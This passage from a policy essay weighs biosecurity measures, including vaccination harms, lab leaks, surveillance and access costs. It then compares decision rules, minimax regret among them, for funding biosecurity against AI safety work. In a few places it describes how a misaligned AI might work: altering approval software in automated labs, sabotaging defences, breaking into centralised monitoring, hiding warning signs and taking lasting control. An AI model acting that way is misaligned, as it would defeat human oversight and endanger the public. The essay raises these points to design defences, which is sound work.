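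A programme can also use staff time that its price doesn't include. In December 2002 the US government announced a plan to vaccinate 500,000 health workers against smallpox, and then up to 10 million emergency workers. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* cites a survey in which 79% of local health agencies said the work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some agencies delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one was short of staff for a tuberculosis outbreak. Fewer than 40,000 people received the vaccine, about 8% of the first target.

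Capping the share of a stockpile budget spent on any one disease would reduce the first problem. To address the second, a government can ask local agencies, before it sets a target, which services they would cut to meet it.

### Injury

In early 1976, a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of the government's effort to vaccinate the whole country. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but no pandemic followed.

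Some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and searched the country for cases. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), they found 1,098 patients, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway, so the study compared vaccinated with unvaccinated adults and estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. That implies up to about 450 extra cases.

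A longer trial would probably have missed the 1976 vaccine's link to Guillain-Barré syndrome. At a risk of one in 100,000, researchers would expect 0.3 cases among 30,000 volunteers. Only monitoring after vaccination begins can reliably find such a rare injury, so a government that wants vaccines within 100 days should pay for that monitoring in advance. The 1976 vaccine's risk was also unusually high. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the extra risk from later flu vaccines at one or two cases per million doses, in seasons when there is any increase.

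Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to act, because overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They explain that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic would kill 100 people in every 100,000 and that immediate vaccination would save 50 of them. Even if each case of Guillain-Barré counts as a death, vaccinating at once is better than doing nothing when the chance of a pandemic is above 2%. But if stored vaccine could still save 40 of the 50, vaccinating at once is better than storing the vaccine only when that chance is above roughly 10%. Comparing immediate vaccination only with doing nothing therefore gives the adviser's proposal too little attention.

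The 2003 smallpox vaccination drive had a similar problem. *Myocarditis, pericarditis, and dilated cardiomyopathy after smallpox vaccination among civilians* (2008) reports 21 cases of heart inflammation among 37,901 vaccinated civilians, or 5.5 per 10,000. Nine went to hospital and none died. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million emergency workers would have caused about 5,500 cases. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* found a lower rate of 1.61 per 10,000 among healthy military personnel having their first smallpox vaccine, but this was still more than seven times the normal rate. Since nobody had smallpox, the benefit depended entirely on the chance of an attack, and the government said it had no information that one was imminent.

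One university health system planned to vaccinate its staff only if a smallpox case appeared anywhere in the world, if the government reported a serious risk, or if someone found the virus outside the two approved repositories. Written triggers like these keep most of the benefit of a stored vaccine without injuring people if the threat never arrives.

Compensation for vaccine injuries should also be in place before vaccination begins. In January 1976, before the swine flu outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to provide it. The Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem." Manufacturers later refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government took on their liability, which made the public suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. The government made much the same mistake in 2003, when it began smallpox vaccinations before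 compensation for injuries became law in April (Institute of Medicine, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program*, 2005).

### Leakage

The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the biodefence scientist Bruce Ivins had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. He had killed himself in 2008, before any trial.

A year later, the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) announced that an independent review had found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask at Ivins's laboratory, as the FBI had said, but that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The committee did not see classified material and took no position on anyone's guilt. Its findings weaken the scientific case against Ivins but do not clear him. If the FBI was right, both the anthrax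 and the attacker came from American work on defending against anthrax.

The government responded to the letters by paying for more laboratories that handle dangerous agents. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment had risen from five to 15, including at least one still in planning. By 2008 the CDC had 1,362 registered laboratories at the next level down, according to The Scientist. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that several agencies had paid for this growth separately, and that nobody was assessing the total risk or could say whether the country had more laboratories than it needed.

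The risk depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of buildings. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle the most tightly regulated agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees this work. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of stealing or releasing an agent in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year would be about 0.9%. Doubling the number of people would roughly double that chance.

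The programme reports that, since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. This is reassuring, but 22 years is a short time to judge a rare event. If the chance of a public outbreak were 3% a year, the chance of seeing none in 22 years would still be about half. The FBI's electronic check of each applicant's records also cannot detect a private grudge. The check led to 18 people being excluded in 2024, most often because they were in the country unlawfully.

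A government can limit this harm by keeping dangerous agents at fewer sites, requiring two people to be present when anyone handles them, and estimating the total risk before it pays for another laboratory.

Scientists disagree most sharply about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say the results show which natural viruses to watch and help researchers prepare vaccines. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on flu in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose team had done some of these experiments, replied that they had ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his, and that the real risk was far lower.

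Even by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a year of experiments would have to save 2,000 lives to offset the deaths it would be expected to cause, and neither side of the debate can show how many it saves. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, allowed it again under special review in 2017, and ordered new restrictions in May 2025. A sensible rule is to fund such an experiment only if outside reviewers agree that no safer one could answer the same question.

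### Suspicion

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons allows countries to work with dangerous agents for protection, but a defensive laboratory can look much like an offensive one. In "Biodefense Crossing the Line" (2004), Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel criticised plans for a new American biodefence centre that would study threats partly by producing and testing agents an enemy might use. They argued that this could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would see it that way. Leonard had led the American team that negotiated the treaty.

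Secrecy makes the problem worse. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that the government described as defensive. The United States had not mentioned them in its annual declarations under the treaty, and had rejected a draft inspection agreement weeks earlier. If a rival responds by expanding its own programme, a measure meant to protect against terrorists will have increased the danger from states.

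Visits can ease suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme, said he had believed the United States was secretly running its own programme until he toured American sites in 1991. But openness cannot prevent every accusation. The Pentagon has published figures showing that it spent about $200 million from 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, yet in 2022 Russia accused it of developing weapons there. Even so, only China joined Russia in voting for an inquiry at the UN Security Council. A government should therefore declare its defensive projects, invite foreign scientists to visit, and have independent experts with security clearance review whatever must stay secret.

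### Liberty and access

In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in the sewage from one dormitory. It tested the 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected but had no symptoms. This was a success for public health, but the same method could help an employer or the police look for drug use. Sampling one building can lead investigators to individuals, although a sample from a million people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Metagenomic sequencing adds to the privacy concern because it also reads human DNA.

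A sewage programme can protect privacy by sampling at treatment plants, deleting human sequences before storing the data, and working under a law that bars police access. The programme would lose some early detection in places such as care homes, where officials could ask residents for permission to sample.

Limits on access can slow the research that produces defences. In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened security rules in 2001 and 2002, and found that the cost per published paper had risen two- to fivefold. The expense of starting new laboratories may account for part of the increase.

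DNA screening has a similar cost, which a planner can estimate. If software flags 10,000 legitimate orders a year, each flag delays a project by three days, and each lost day costs $500, the annual total is $15 million. With an average delay of three weeks, it is $105 million. These figures are invented, but an official could ask suppliers for real ones.

The delays are unlikely to affect all researchers equally. A supplier may recognise a famous university at once but take weeks to verify a small institute in a poorer country, or refuse its order. Tiered access to biological data could have the same flaw, because someone has to decide which scientists are legitimate. A fair scheme would verify each institution once instead of at every order, set a deadline for appeals, and publish the number of refusals by country.

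Scientists in poorer countries can also suffer for raising an alarm. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days more than 50 countries had imposed travel measures. Cancelled flights then threatened the supply of sequencing chemicals to South African laboratories. Countries that expect this treatment have a reason to report late, which would waste much of the money spent on early detection. A network that relies on their reports should guarantee their supplies and agree in advance to help cover their losses.

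### Measures that help against one threat and worsen another

Some measures reduce the danger from one source but increase it from another. The last column gives the design choice that would most limit the harm.

| Measure | Helps against | May worsen | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting unknown viruses | Natural outbreaks | Lone misusers, states, accidents | Study infections in people and don't rank wild viruses by danger |
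| Automated laboratories | Any outbreak that needs a fast vaccine | Misaligned AI, unskilled misusers | Require a person to release materials and products |
| Biological AI models built for defence | Natural and altered pathogens | Skilled misusers, states | Give the strongest abilities only to verified users |
| Centralised monitoring | Natural outbreaks, lone misusers | Misaligned AI, abusive governments | Use several independent centres that hold little personal data |
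| Fast vaccine production | Most contagious diseases | States that want to protect their own side before attacking | Share the technology widely |

Virus collection shows how the balance of benefits and risks can change. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to find unknown viruses in wildlife. The agency ended the project early, in 2023, after scientists and officials warned that the work might cause the kind of outbreak it was meant to prevent.

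Suppose a wild virus has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic naturally, and that finding it early would let defenders halve the damage. If publishing its sequence adds a 1% chance that someone builds and releases the virus, a pandemic becomes twice as likely and the benefit disappears. If the added chance is higher, the discovery does more harm than good. As AI enables more people to turn a published sequence into a virus, a project that was worthwhile ten years ago could become dangerous even if its methods stay the same.

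The main worry about automated laboratories is that they remove one of the few reasons a limited AI still needs people. Chan and colleagues describe AI-directed robots that grew cells about as well as human workers. Such a system could speed up vaccine work at night and in an epidemic, when staff are scarce. Requiring a person to approve each new project and physically hand over the product would reduce that speed only slightly. The approval should not depend on software that the AI can alter.

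Biological models can serve attackers and defenders with little modification. In one case Chan and colleagues describe, researchers used a model to design more stable versions of a bird flu protein, which could help vaccine developers. In another, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Developers do not seem to be restricting the riskiest tools. The survey Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between how useful a biological tool was for misuse and how easily people could get it. Managed access is possible, though. Anthropic has reported that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, but Axios notes that the company does not offer such research abilities for general use in its most capable model.

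Centralised monitoring can detect patterns too faint for any single city to notice. But it also gives a misaligned AI a single system to break into, and an abusive government a single place from which to watch everybody. If an attacker has a 10% chance of silencing any one centre, the chance of silencing three independent centres is 0.1%. However, if any of the three can raise the alarm, false alarms roughly triple, so the budget must cover staff to investigate them. The centres also need different software, or one flaw could silence all three.

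## Combining the results: dominance, expected value and minimax regret

A measure may help against one threat and do little against another, so an official who wants to rank several measures needs a rule for combining the results across threats. Reasonable rules can produce different rankings from the same figures. One can put physical barriers first, another outbreak detection, and a third AI safety work unrelated to biology.

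The figures in the table are invented. Each row except the last is a way to spend the same sum, and each number is the benefit minus the cost, say in tens of millions of dollars. "Other AI safety work" means research on making AI systems trustworthy and keeping them under control.

| Option (invented net benefits) | Natural outbreak | Lone misuser | State programme | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
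| DNA screening | −1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Detection and vaccines | 15 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Physical barriers | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Other AI safety work | 0 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column assumes that a different danger does the most harm during the budget period. Other AI safety work scores 0 against natural outbreaks on the assumption that its side benefits, such as more reliable software, just cover its cost. In symbols, u(a, s) is the net benefit of option a if column s is the true one, so u(barriers, lone misuser) is 12. Real figures would come from trials, pandemic records and estimates of harm, and most would be wide ranges.

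### What "no regret" means in climate policy

The phrase "no regret" comes from climate policy. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a passage in an assessment by the United Nations climate science panel, defines such options as ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that have a negative net cost. By convention, the calculation leaves out the benefit of avoiding climate change. If a landlord spends $10,000 on insulation and saves $12,000 on heating, the work is worth doing even if the climate never changes. A later IPCC assessment (2007) added that side benefits can be about as large as the cost of cutting emissions, though estimates vary widely.

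The equivalent test for AI-enabled bioweapons is to leave out every attack and count only the column for natural outbreaks. Detection and vaccines pass with 15, and barriers pass with 10. Screening fails with −1, and other AI safety work scores 0.

The no-regret claim about biosecurity is stricter because it requires a positive number in every column. Detection and barriers still pass in this table. Screening fails again because it has a small loss in the first column, although it is by far the best defence against a lone misuser.

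### Dominance removes only one option

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Charles Manski, an economist who studies how governments can choose policies when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists generally agree nobody should choose a dominated option.

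Barriers dominate doing nothing, and so do detection and vaccines. Other AI safety work also dominates doing nothing, although the two tie in the first column. An official can therefore rule out doing nothing without settling any argument about AI.

Dominance can't eliminate any of the four remaining options, because each is the best in one column. Detection is best against nature, screening against a lone misuser, barriers against a state, and other AI safety work against a misaligned AI. Manski calls choosing among undominated options the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty. He adds that we can call such an option reasonable under some stated rule, but not optimal.

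Barriers do better than doing nothing in all four columns, but in three of them some other option on the list does better than barriers. This is the main weakness of the argument that biosecurity is worthwhile whatever the threat.

### Expected value

The oldest rule is expected value, which multiplies each net benefit by the probability of its column and adds the results, as in the estimates of average pandemic losses. Suppose the official assigns a probability of 0.5 to a natural outbreak, 0.2 to a lone misuser, 0.2 to a state and 0.1 to a misaligned AI. Detection and vaccines then score 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 11.0. They rank first, ahead of barriers at 10.2, other AI safety work at 4.6 and screening at 3.9.

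Nobody knows the right weight for misaligned AI. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. The next table does this for the weight on misaligned AI, keeping the other three weights in the ratio 5 : 2 : 2.

| Weight on misaligned AI | Screening | Detection and vaccines | Barriers | Other AI safety work |
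|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 | **12.1** | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.9 | **11.0** | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 9.3 | **9.8** | 8.8 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 7.7 | 9.5 | **13.1** |

If the weight on misaligned AI is *w*, detection is worth 12.11(1 − *w*) + *w*, barriers are worth 10.44(1 − *w*) + 8*w*, and other AI safety work is worth 1.78(1 − *w*) + 30*w*. Detection is therefore best when *w* is below about 19%, barriers are best between about 19% and 28%, and other AI safety work is best above about 28%.

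Two well-informed officials could easily put the weight at 10% and 30%, and they would then buy different things. They would lose little by compromising on barriers, which are within 1.3 points of the best option at any weight from 5% to 30%. This is a better argument for barriers than showing that they beat doing nothing, because it compares them with the other things the money could buy. The argument is weaker at a weight of 40%, where barriers fall 3.6 points behind the best option.

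### Regret

Some officials will refuse to give probabilities at all, or will find that their committee can't agree on any. The statistician Leonard Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, proposed a rule for people in this position. It measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in each column:

R(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Here b ranges over every option on the list. Against a lone misuser, screening is the best option, worth 20. Barriers are worth 12, so their regret in that column is 8. An option has zero regret in any column where it is the best choice.

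Suppose first that the official works in a health ministry and can fund only biosecurity. The options are then screening, detection, barriers and funding nothing, and their regrets are as follows.

| Option | Natural outbreak | Lone misuser | State programme | Misaligned AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 16 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Detection and vaccines | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
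| Physical barriers | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| Nothing | 15 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. That option is barriers, whose largest regret is 8, only one point lower than detection's. If barriers were worth 10 against a lone misuser instead of 12, their largest regret would be 10 and detection would be the choice.

People often confuse minimax regret with maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst result. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes Savage's description of maximin as "ultra-pessimistic". The worst results here are −1 for screening, 1 for detection, 8 for barriers and 0 for doing nothing, so barriers win under maximin too. But the two rules often disagree. An option worth 100 in three columns and 7 in the fourth would lose to barriers under maximin, because 7 is less than 8.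 It would win easily under minimax regret, because it falls short of the best by only one point, in one column.

### Adding other AI safety work to the list

Now suppose the official works for a foundation that can also pay for other AI safety work. The best result in the misaligned AI column rises from 8 to 30, and the maximums in the first three columns stay the same.

| Option | Largest regret, biosecurity only | Largest regret, with other AI safety work |
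|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 16 | 28 |
| Detection and vaccines | 9 | 29 |
| Physical barriers | **8** | 22 |
| Other AI safety work | not on the list | **15** |
| Nothing | 20 | 30 |

Other AI safety work has the lowest maximum regret, at 15. The barriers are unchanged and still beat doing nothing in every column, so they are a no-regret investment in the everyday sense, but their maximum regret in Savage's sense is 22. An option has no regret in Savage's sense only if it is the best on the list in every column, and none of these comes close to that.

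Minimax regret ignores how likely each column is. Other AI safety work would have the lowest maximum regret even if the chance of a misaligned AI were one in a million, as long as that column stayed in the table. Without it, barriers would have the lowest, at 8. Deciding which threats to list is therefore as important as any number in the table. Manski says the list should contain only possibilities that are credible given theory and evidence, and he concedes that decision theory cannot handle possibilities nobody has thought of.

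The result also depends on measuring regret in absolute terms. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best result in the column, because missing $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned a million. By that measure, barriers are the best choice, because they lose at most 73% of what the official could have had (22 out of 30). Other AI safety work loses 100% in the natural outbreak column, where it gets 0 out of a possible 15. For money that saves lives, absolute regret seems the better measure, since a life lost in a large disaster counts as much as one lost in a small outbreak.

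A less obvious assumption is that only one of the four columns can occur, when influenza continues whether or not a terrorist is at work. To allow for this, the official could add each option's figure for natural outbreaks to its figures in the other three columns. This counts each option's cost twice, but if the four options cost the same, the double counting doesn't change the gaps between them. Detection is then worth 15, 26, 21 and 16, and barriers 10, 22, 20 and 18. The largest regrets become 12 for barriers, 14 for detection, 21 for other AI safety work and 29 for screening, so minimax regret favours barriers.

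That correction is fair for lone misusers and states. But if a misaligned AI took lasting control, the savings from later outbreaks might never occur. If the last column keeps its original figures and only the other two attack columns include natural outbreaks, other AI safety work comes out ahead again, by 21 to 22. An analyst can reverse the result with a modelling choice that few readers would notice, so a budget paper should explain what each column includes.

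### How the list of options changes the ranking

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on which other options are available. This happens in the tables above. In the biosecurity-only list, detection (9) ranks well ahead of screening (16). Adding other AI safety work to the list changes neither option, but screening (28) then ranks just ahead of detection (29).

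The effect can be much larger. Suppose someone offers the health ministry a programme to find lone attackers before they act. It is worth 40 against a lone misuser, 0 against a state or a misaligned AI, and −2 if there are only natural outbreaks. Adding it doubles the best result in the lone misuser column from 20 to 40.

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 16 | 20 |
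| Detection and vaccines | 9 | 29 |
| Physical barriers | 8 | 28 |
| The new programme | not on the list | 17 |
| Nothing | 20 | 40 |

The new programme wins with 17, but adding it has also moved screening ahead of barriers. If a court later blocked the programme, the ministry would buy screening if it took its second choice, but barriers if it recalculated without the programme. The ministry would have learned nothing about screening or barriers from the ruling, so it is hard to see why its replacement should depend on which method it uses.

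Chernoff's objection is strongest when nobody would choose the added option. Suppose that, instead of the programme to find attackers, the ministry could fund a flu vaccine worth 20 in the natural outbreak column and 0 in the others. The vaccine's largest regret is 20, as bad as doing nothing. But it raises the best result in the natural outbreak column from 15 to 20, so the regret of barriers there rises from 5 to 10. Detection's largest regret is still 9, so adding the vaccine ranks detection above barriers, even though the ministry will not buy the vaccine.

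Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, illustrates the absurdity with a customer who tells the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken. Advocates can also exploit the effect. A supporter of detection who knows that the ministry uses minimax regret could add the flu vaccine to the options just to stop the ministry from choosing barriers.

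Expected value does not have this problem. With fixed weights, detection scores 11.0 and barriers 10.2 whatever other options are on the list. Maximin doesn't have it either, but it treats two options with the same worst result as equal, even when one is far better in every other scenario.

### The case for minimax regret and the case against it

Savage accepted that Chernoff's example was absurd but thought it a limited objection to minimax regret. He saw the method as a rule of thumb for people who could not say what "best" meant because they had no usable probabilities, and he knew of nobody who claimed that it finds the best option. He added that the problem is hard to avoid without probabilities, because anyone who ranks options consistently, and whose ranking of two options never depends on the columns in which they give the same result, is in effect already using probabilities.

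Manski (2019) replies to Chernoff more directly in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, arguing that keeping the same ranking when the list changes is not a virtue in itself. This is somewhat convincing for an official who makes one decision from a fixed list and wants to limit the harm from being wrong. It is less convincing for a budget that several departments negotiate, where proposals are added and dropped every week.

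The rule is also attractive because it needs no probabilities and takes every column into account, whereas a single bad number can decide the result under maximin. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls it a reasonable choice when the probabilities are hard to judge in advance.

A planner can also use minimax regret to decide how far to trust imperfect evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye about studies that may not measure exactly what the planner needs to know. Suppose a trial of germicidal lamps in care homes is the only evidence for putting them in offices. If offices are very similar to care homes, the planner should do what the trial favours. If the two might differ a good deal, the planner should hedge, and be less likely to install lamps than the trial alone would suggest. If they might differ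 enormously, the planner should ignore the trial.

Another objection applies even if the list stays the same. It rests on an example that Savage attributes to the statistician Herman Rubin and that Hodges and Lehmann published. The task is to estimate a coin's chance of heads from a very large number of tosses. The natural estimate is the share of tosses that came up heads. The minimax estimate is slightly different. With the number of tosses Savage chose, it is better only if the coin is within about four percentage points of fair, and then by at most 0.64%. For every other coin, the natural estimate is better. The same could happen with a budget. Minimax regret would choose an option with regrets of 8, 8, 8 and 8 over one with regrets of 8.1, 0, 0 and 0, though almost anybody would prefer the second. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the statistical methods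 he had come to consider ill-founded.

Savage suggested that minimax regret could also be applied to group decisions, with each column standing for a committee member's opinion instead of a possible future. The regret in a column is then the size of that member's complaint, and minimax regret selects the option that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. A banquet committee about to order chicken might sensibly switch to duck after hearing that goose was available, because the new option changes how much each member has to complain about. But Lempert and colleagues note that this method is undemocratic, since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or fifty do.

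They also note that members can cheat by exaggerating a value. In the biosecurity-only table, a supporter of screening could claim that it is worth 29 against a lone misuser, not 20. The largest regret would then rise to 17 for barriers and 18 for detection, so screening would win with the smallest, 16. To make screening win under expected value with the original weights, the supporter would have to claim more than 55, which colleagues would be more likely to question.

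Even an honest calculation may support more than one answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several rules for acting on the same evidence can all minimise the maximum regret while recommending different actions.

These criticisms are serious enough that minimax regret should not decide a budget on its own, but it is more useful as a check on expected value. An official could rank the options by expected value over a range of weights, then give the largest regret of each leading option and the column where it occurs. In the full list, detection's largest regret is 29, which occurs if the threat is a misaligned AI. Anyone who supports detection would then have to explain why they accept that risk.

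### Splitting the money

The calculations so far assume that one option gets all the money. Dividing it can greatly reduce the largest regret. If the only options are barriers and other AI safety work, barriers lead by at most 10 (against nature) and other AI safety work leads by at most 22 (against a misaligned AI). The formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives each option a share in proportion to its largest lead, so other AI safety work gets 22/(22 + 10), or 69%, and barriers get 31%.

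The regret is then about 6.9 in both of those columns and lower in the other two. The largest regret would be 10 if everything went to other AI safety work, and 22 if everything went to barriers. Splitting makes some error certain but keeps it small, which Manski compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

The argument also works with the full list. If barriers and other AI safety work each get half, the results are 5, 8.5, 6.5 and 19, and the largest regret is 11.5, compared with 15 for the best single option.

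If half the money buys half the benefit, as it might with respirators for essential workers, expected value gives no such reason to split. The value of a mixture is then the average of its parts, which can't be higher than the better part. Often, though, the first few million dollars do the most good, and then expected value also favours a split. Half the money can also buy less than half the benefit. For example, a screening law that covers only some suppliers could leave attackers free to use the others.

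### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues use regret less mechanically, to look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a choice of strategy. People propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it has high regret. People then revise the strategy and repeat the search. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with planning around a single best-estimate future.

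The method improves on a four-column table because each column groups different cases together. "Misaligned AI" covers both a limited system that needs human helpers and a far superior one that does not, and barriers could be worth 15 against the first and almost nothing against the second. A search across many versions would show which assumptions the choice depends on, but not how likely they are, and it would miss any scenario that nobody programmed.

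In their worked example on global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust. The strategies that held up best were ones that could change as new information arrived. The invented table can show why. Suppose the official buys barriers now but keeps the right to move half the money to other AI safety work if misaligned AI starts to look like the main danger. The results in the first three columns stay at 10, 12 and 10. In the last column, the result is half of 8 plus half of 30, or 19. The largest regret is 11, lower than that of any single option and slightly lower than the 11.5 from splitting the money at the start.

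The gain depends on a warning arriving in time and on safety research being as useful late as it would have been early. Neither is certain, because a misaligned AI has reasons to hide and research can take years to produce results. If the warning never came, the official would be left with barriers, which have a regret of 22, so the early split is safer for anyone who doubts the signs would be visible.

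The IPCC mentions a broader meaning of "no regrets", not adopted by climate researchers, under which a policy must also not close off better choices later. A ten-year contract for respirators would fail that test even if the respirators paid for themselves. An official who wants to be able to move money later could sign shorter contracts, pay a few AI safety teams enough to keep them together, and write down in advance what evidence would trigger the move.

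## Using robustness to rank biosecurity against other AI safety work

A foundation officer with one budget for all AI risks may distrust rankings by expected value or regret, because critics can challenge every number in them. Many people instead use a simpler heuristic and favour work that helps under many threat models. Biosecurity does well by this standard. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, invited projects to stop "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons.

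### When the heuristic is sound

Someone who trusts their probabilities has no reason to give a measure extra credit for robustness, because its expected value already includes its benefit against each threat. Robustness is a useful heuristic when informed people disagree about the probabilities, as they do for misaligned AI. If a measure is worth about the same whether the chance of a misaligned AI is 5% or 30%, the officer can fund it without settling the dispute.

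For robustness to matter, errors also have to be serious and hard to reverse. A foundation that could correct a wrong guess next year might as well fund what looks best now. But nobody can build a national detection network in the middle of an outbreak, or undo an AI takeover, so it can make sense to give up a little average benefit for protection against the worst mistakes.

The heuristic is safer still if the officer can split the money and each extra million does less good than the one before, since a mistake in the ranking then affects only part of the budget. However, splitting also weakens the case for robust measures, because several specialised measures can cover every threat between them even if none is robust alone.

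### Suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too. She suspects that he started from his love of opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

Lewis accepts that options that are good for one goal are often good for another, but he gives two reasons why the best option for each is still likely to differ. First, reaching the top usually involves a trade-off. Fast runners tend to throw well too, but an elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing. Second, many options are nearly as good as the best one for the first goal, and by chance one of them will probably beat it on the second.

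Suppose there are ten options and four threats, and an option's score against one threat is unrelated to its scores against the others. The chance that the same option is best against all four is then one in 1,000, because the best option against the first threat has a one-in-ten chance of being best against each of the other three. The chance is higher if there are fewer options or the scores are closely related. Lewis would not be very surprised if the best runner over 100 metres also won over 200 metres, but he would be surprised if the same person also won the discus.

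A defence that works against a natural outbreak will probably also work against a lone attacker with an unmodified virus, since the same respirator blocks both viruses. Its success against them is a poorer guide to how well it would work against a misaligned AI, which may be able to sabotage the defence or attack in another way. Evidence that biosecurity is an excellent buy against pandemics is therefore weak evidence that it is the best buy against AI.

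*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that people who give great weight to the far future and people who don't could end up with the same priorities without this being suspicious, though it doesn't claim that they do. Convergence can be real, but a donor still needs a reason to expect it in the case at hand.

Lewis points out that bias doesn't make Oliver wrong, and so suggests checking whether a new belief has changed anything. For example, a foundation might fund vaccine research for ten years, become convinced that AI is the greatest danger, and then conclude that vaccine research is the best response to that as well. Such a large change of mind should alter at least some of its grants.

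Coefficient Giving's priorities look different from those of a funder that cares only about natural disease. Its core interests include respirators, disinfectant vapours, DNA screening and safeguards against the misuse of AI, while metagenomic sequencing, far-UVC lamps and adaptable medicines get lower priority. Other funders' spending may explain part of this ranking, but DNA screening would hardly rank above adaptable vaccines if natural disease were the only threat. A donor who chooses measures for engineered catastrophes should therefore expect less benefit against ordinary disease than the average biosecurity programme provides, and counting both benefits in full would overstate the total.

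Lewis's warning applies to claims that something is best. He thinks it quite likely that the best option for one cause will be "pretty good" for another, which is enough to put biosecurity on an AI safety funder's shortlist.

### How a robust measure can rank too high

Counting threats is a poor way to measure value, because the count depends on how the list groups them. RAND's strategy has six profiles of human attackers. Adding nature and misaligned AI makes eight threats, and a measure that fails only against misaligned AI helps against seven of them. If the list groups the human attackers into just lone misusers and states, the same measure helps against three threats out of four.

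Most of the value may also lie in reducing one threat. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival is about 1% to 3%, compared with roughly 50% within 25 years for a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. If both figures apply to the same period, the first is 2%, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, it would cause about 300 times the excess deaths from COVID-19. Its expected toll is therefore 300 × 0.02, or six times COVID-19's excess deaths, while the expected toll of a pandemic that only matches COVID-19 is half of those deaths. Cutting the extreme risk by a tenth would save more lives on average than eliminating the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19.

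Someone who accepts those figures should choose measures by how well they work in the extreme case, even if they are useless in all other cases. The same logic can favour AI safety work that has nothing to do with biology. With the invented figures used earlier, such work had the highest expected value once the weight on misaligned AI passed about 28%.

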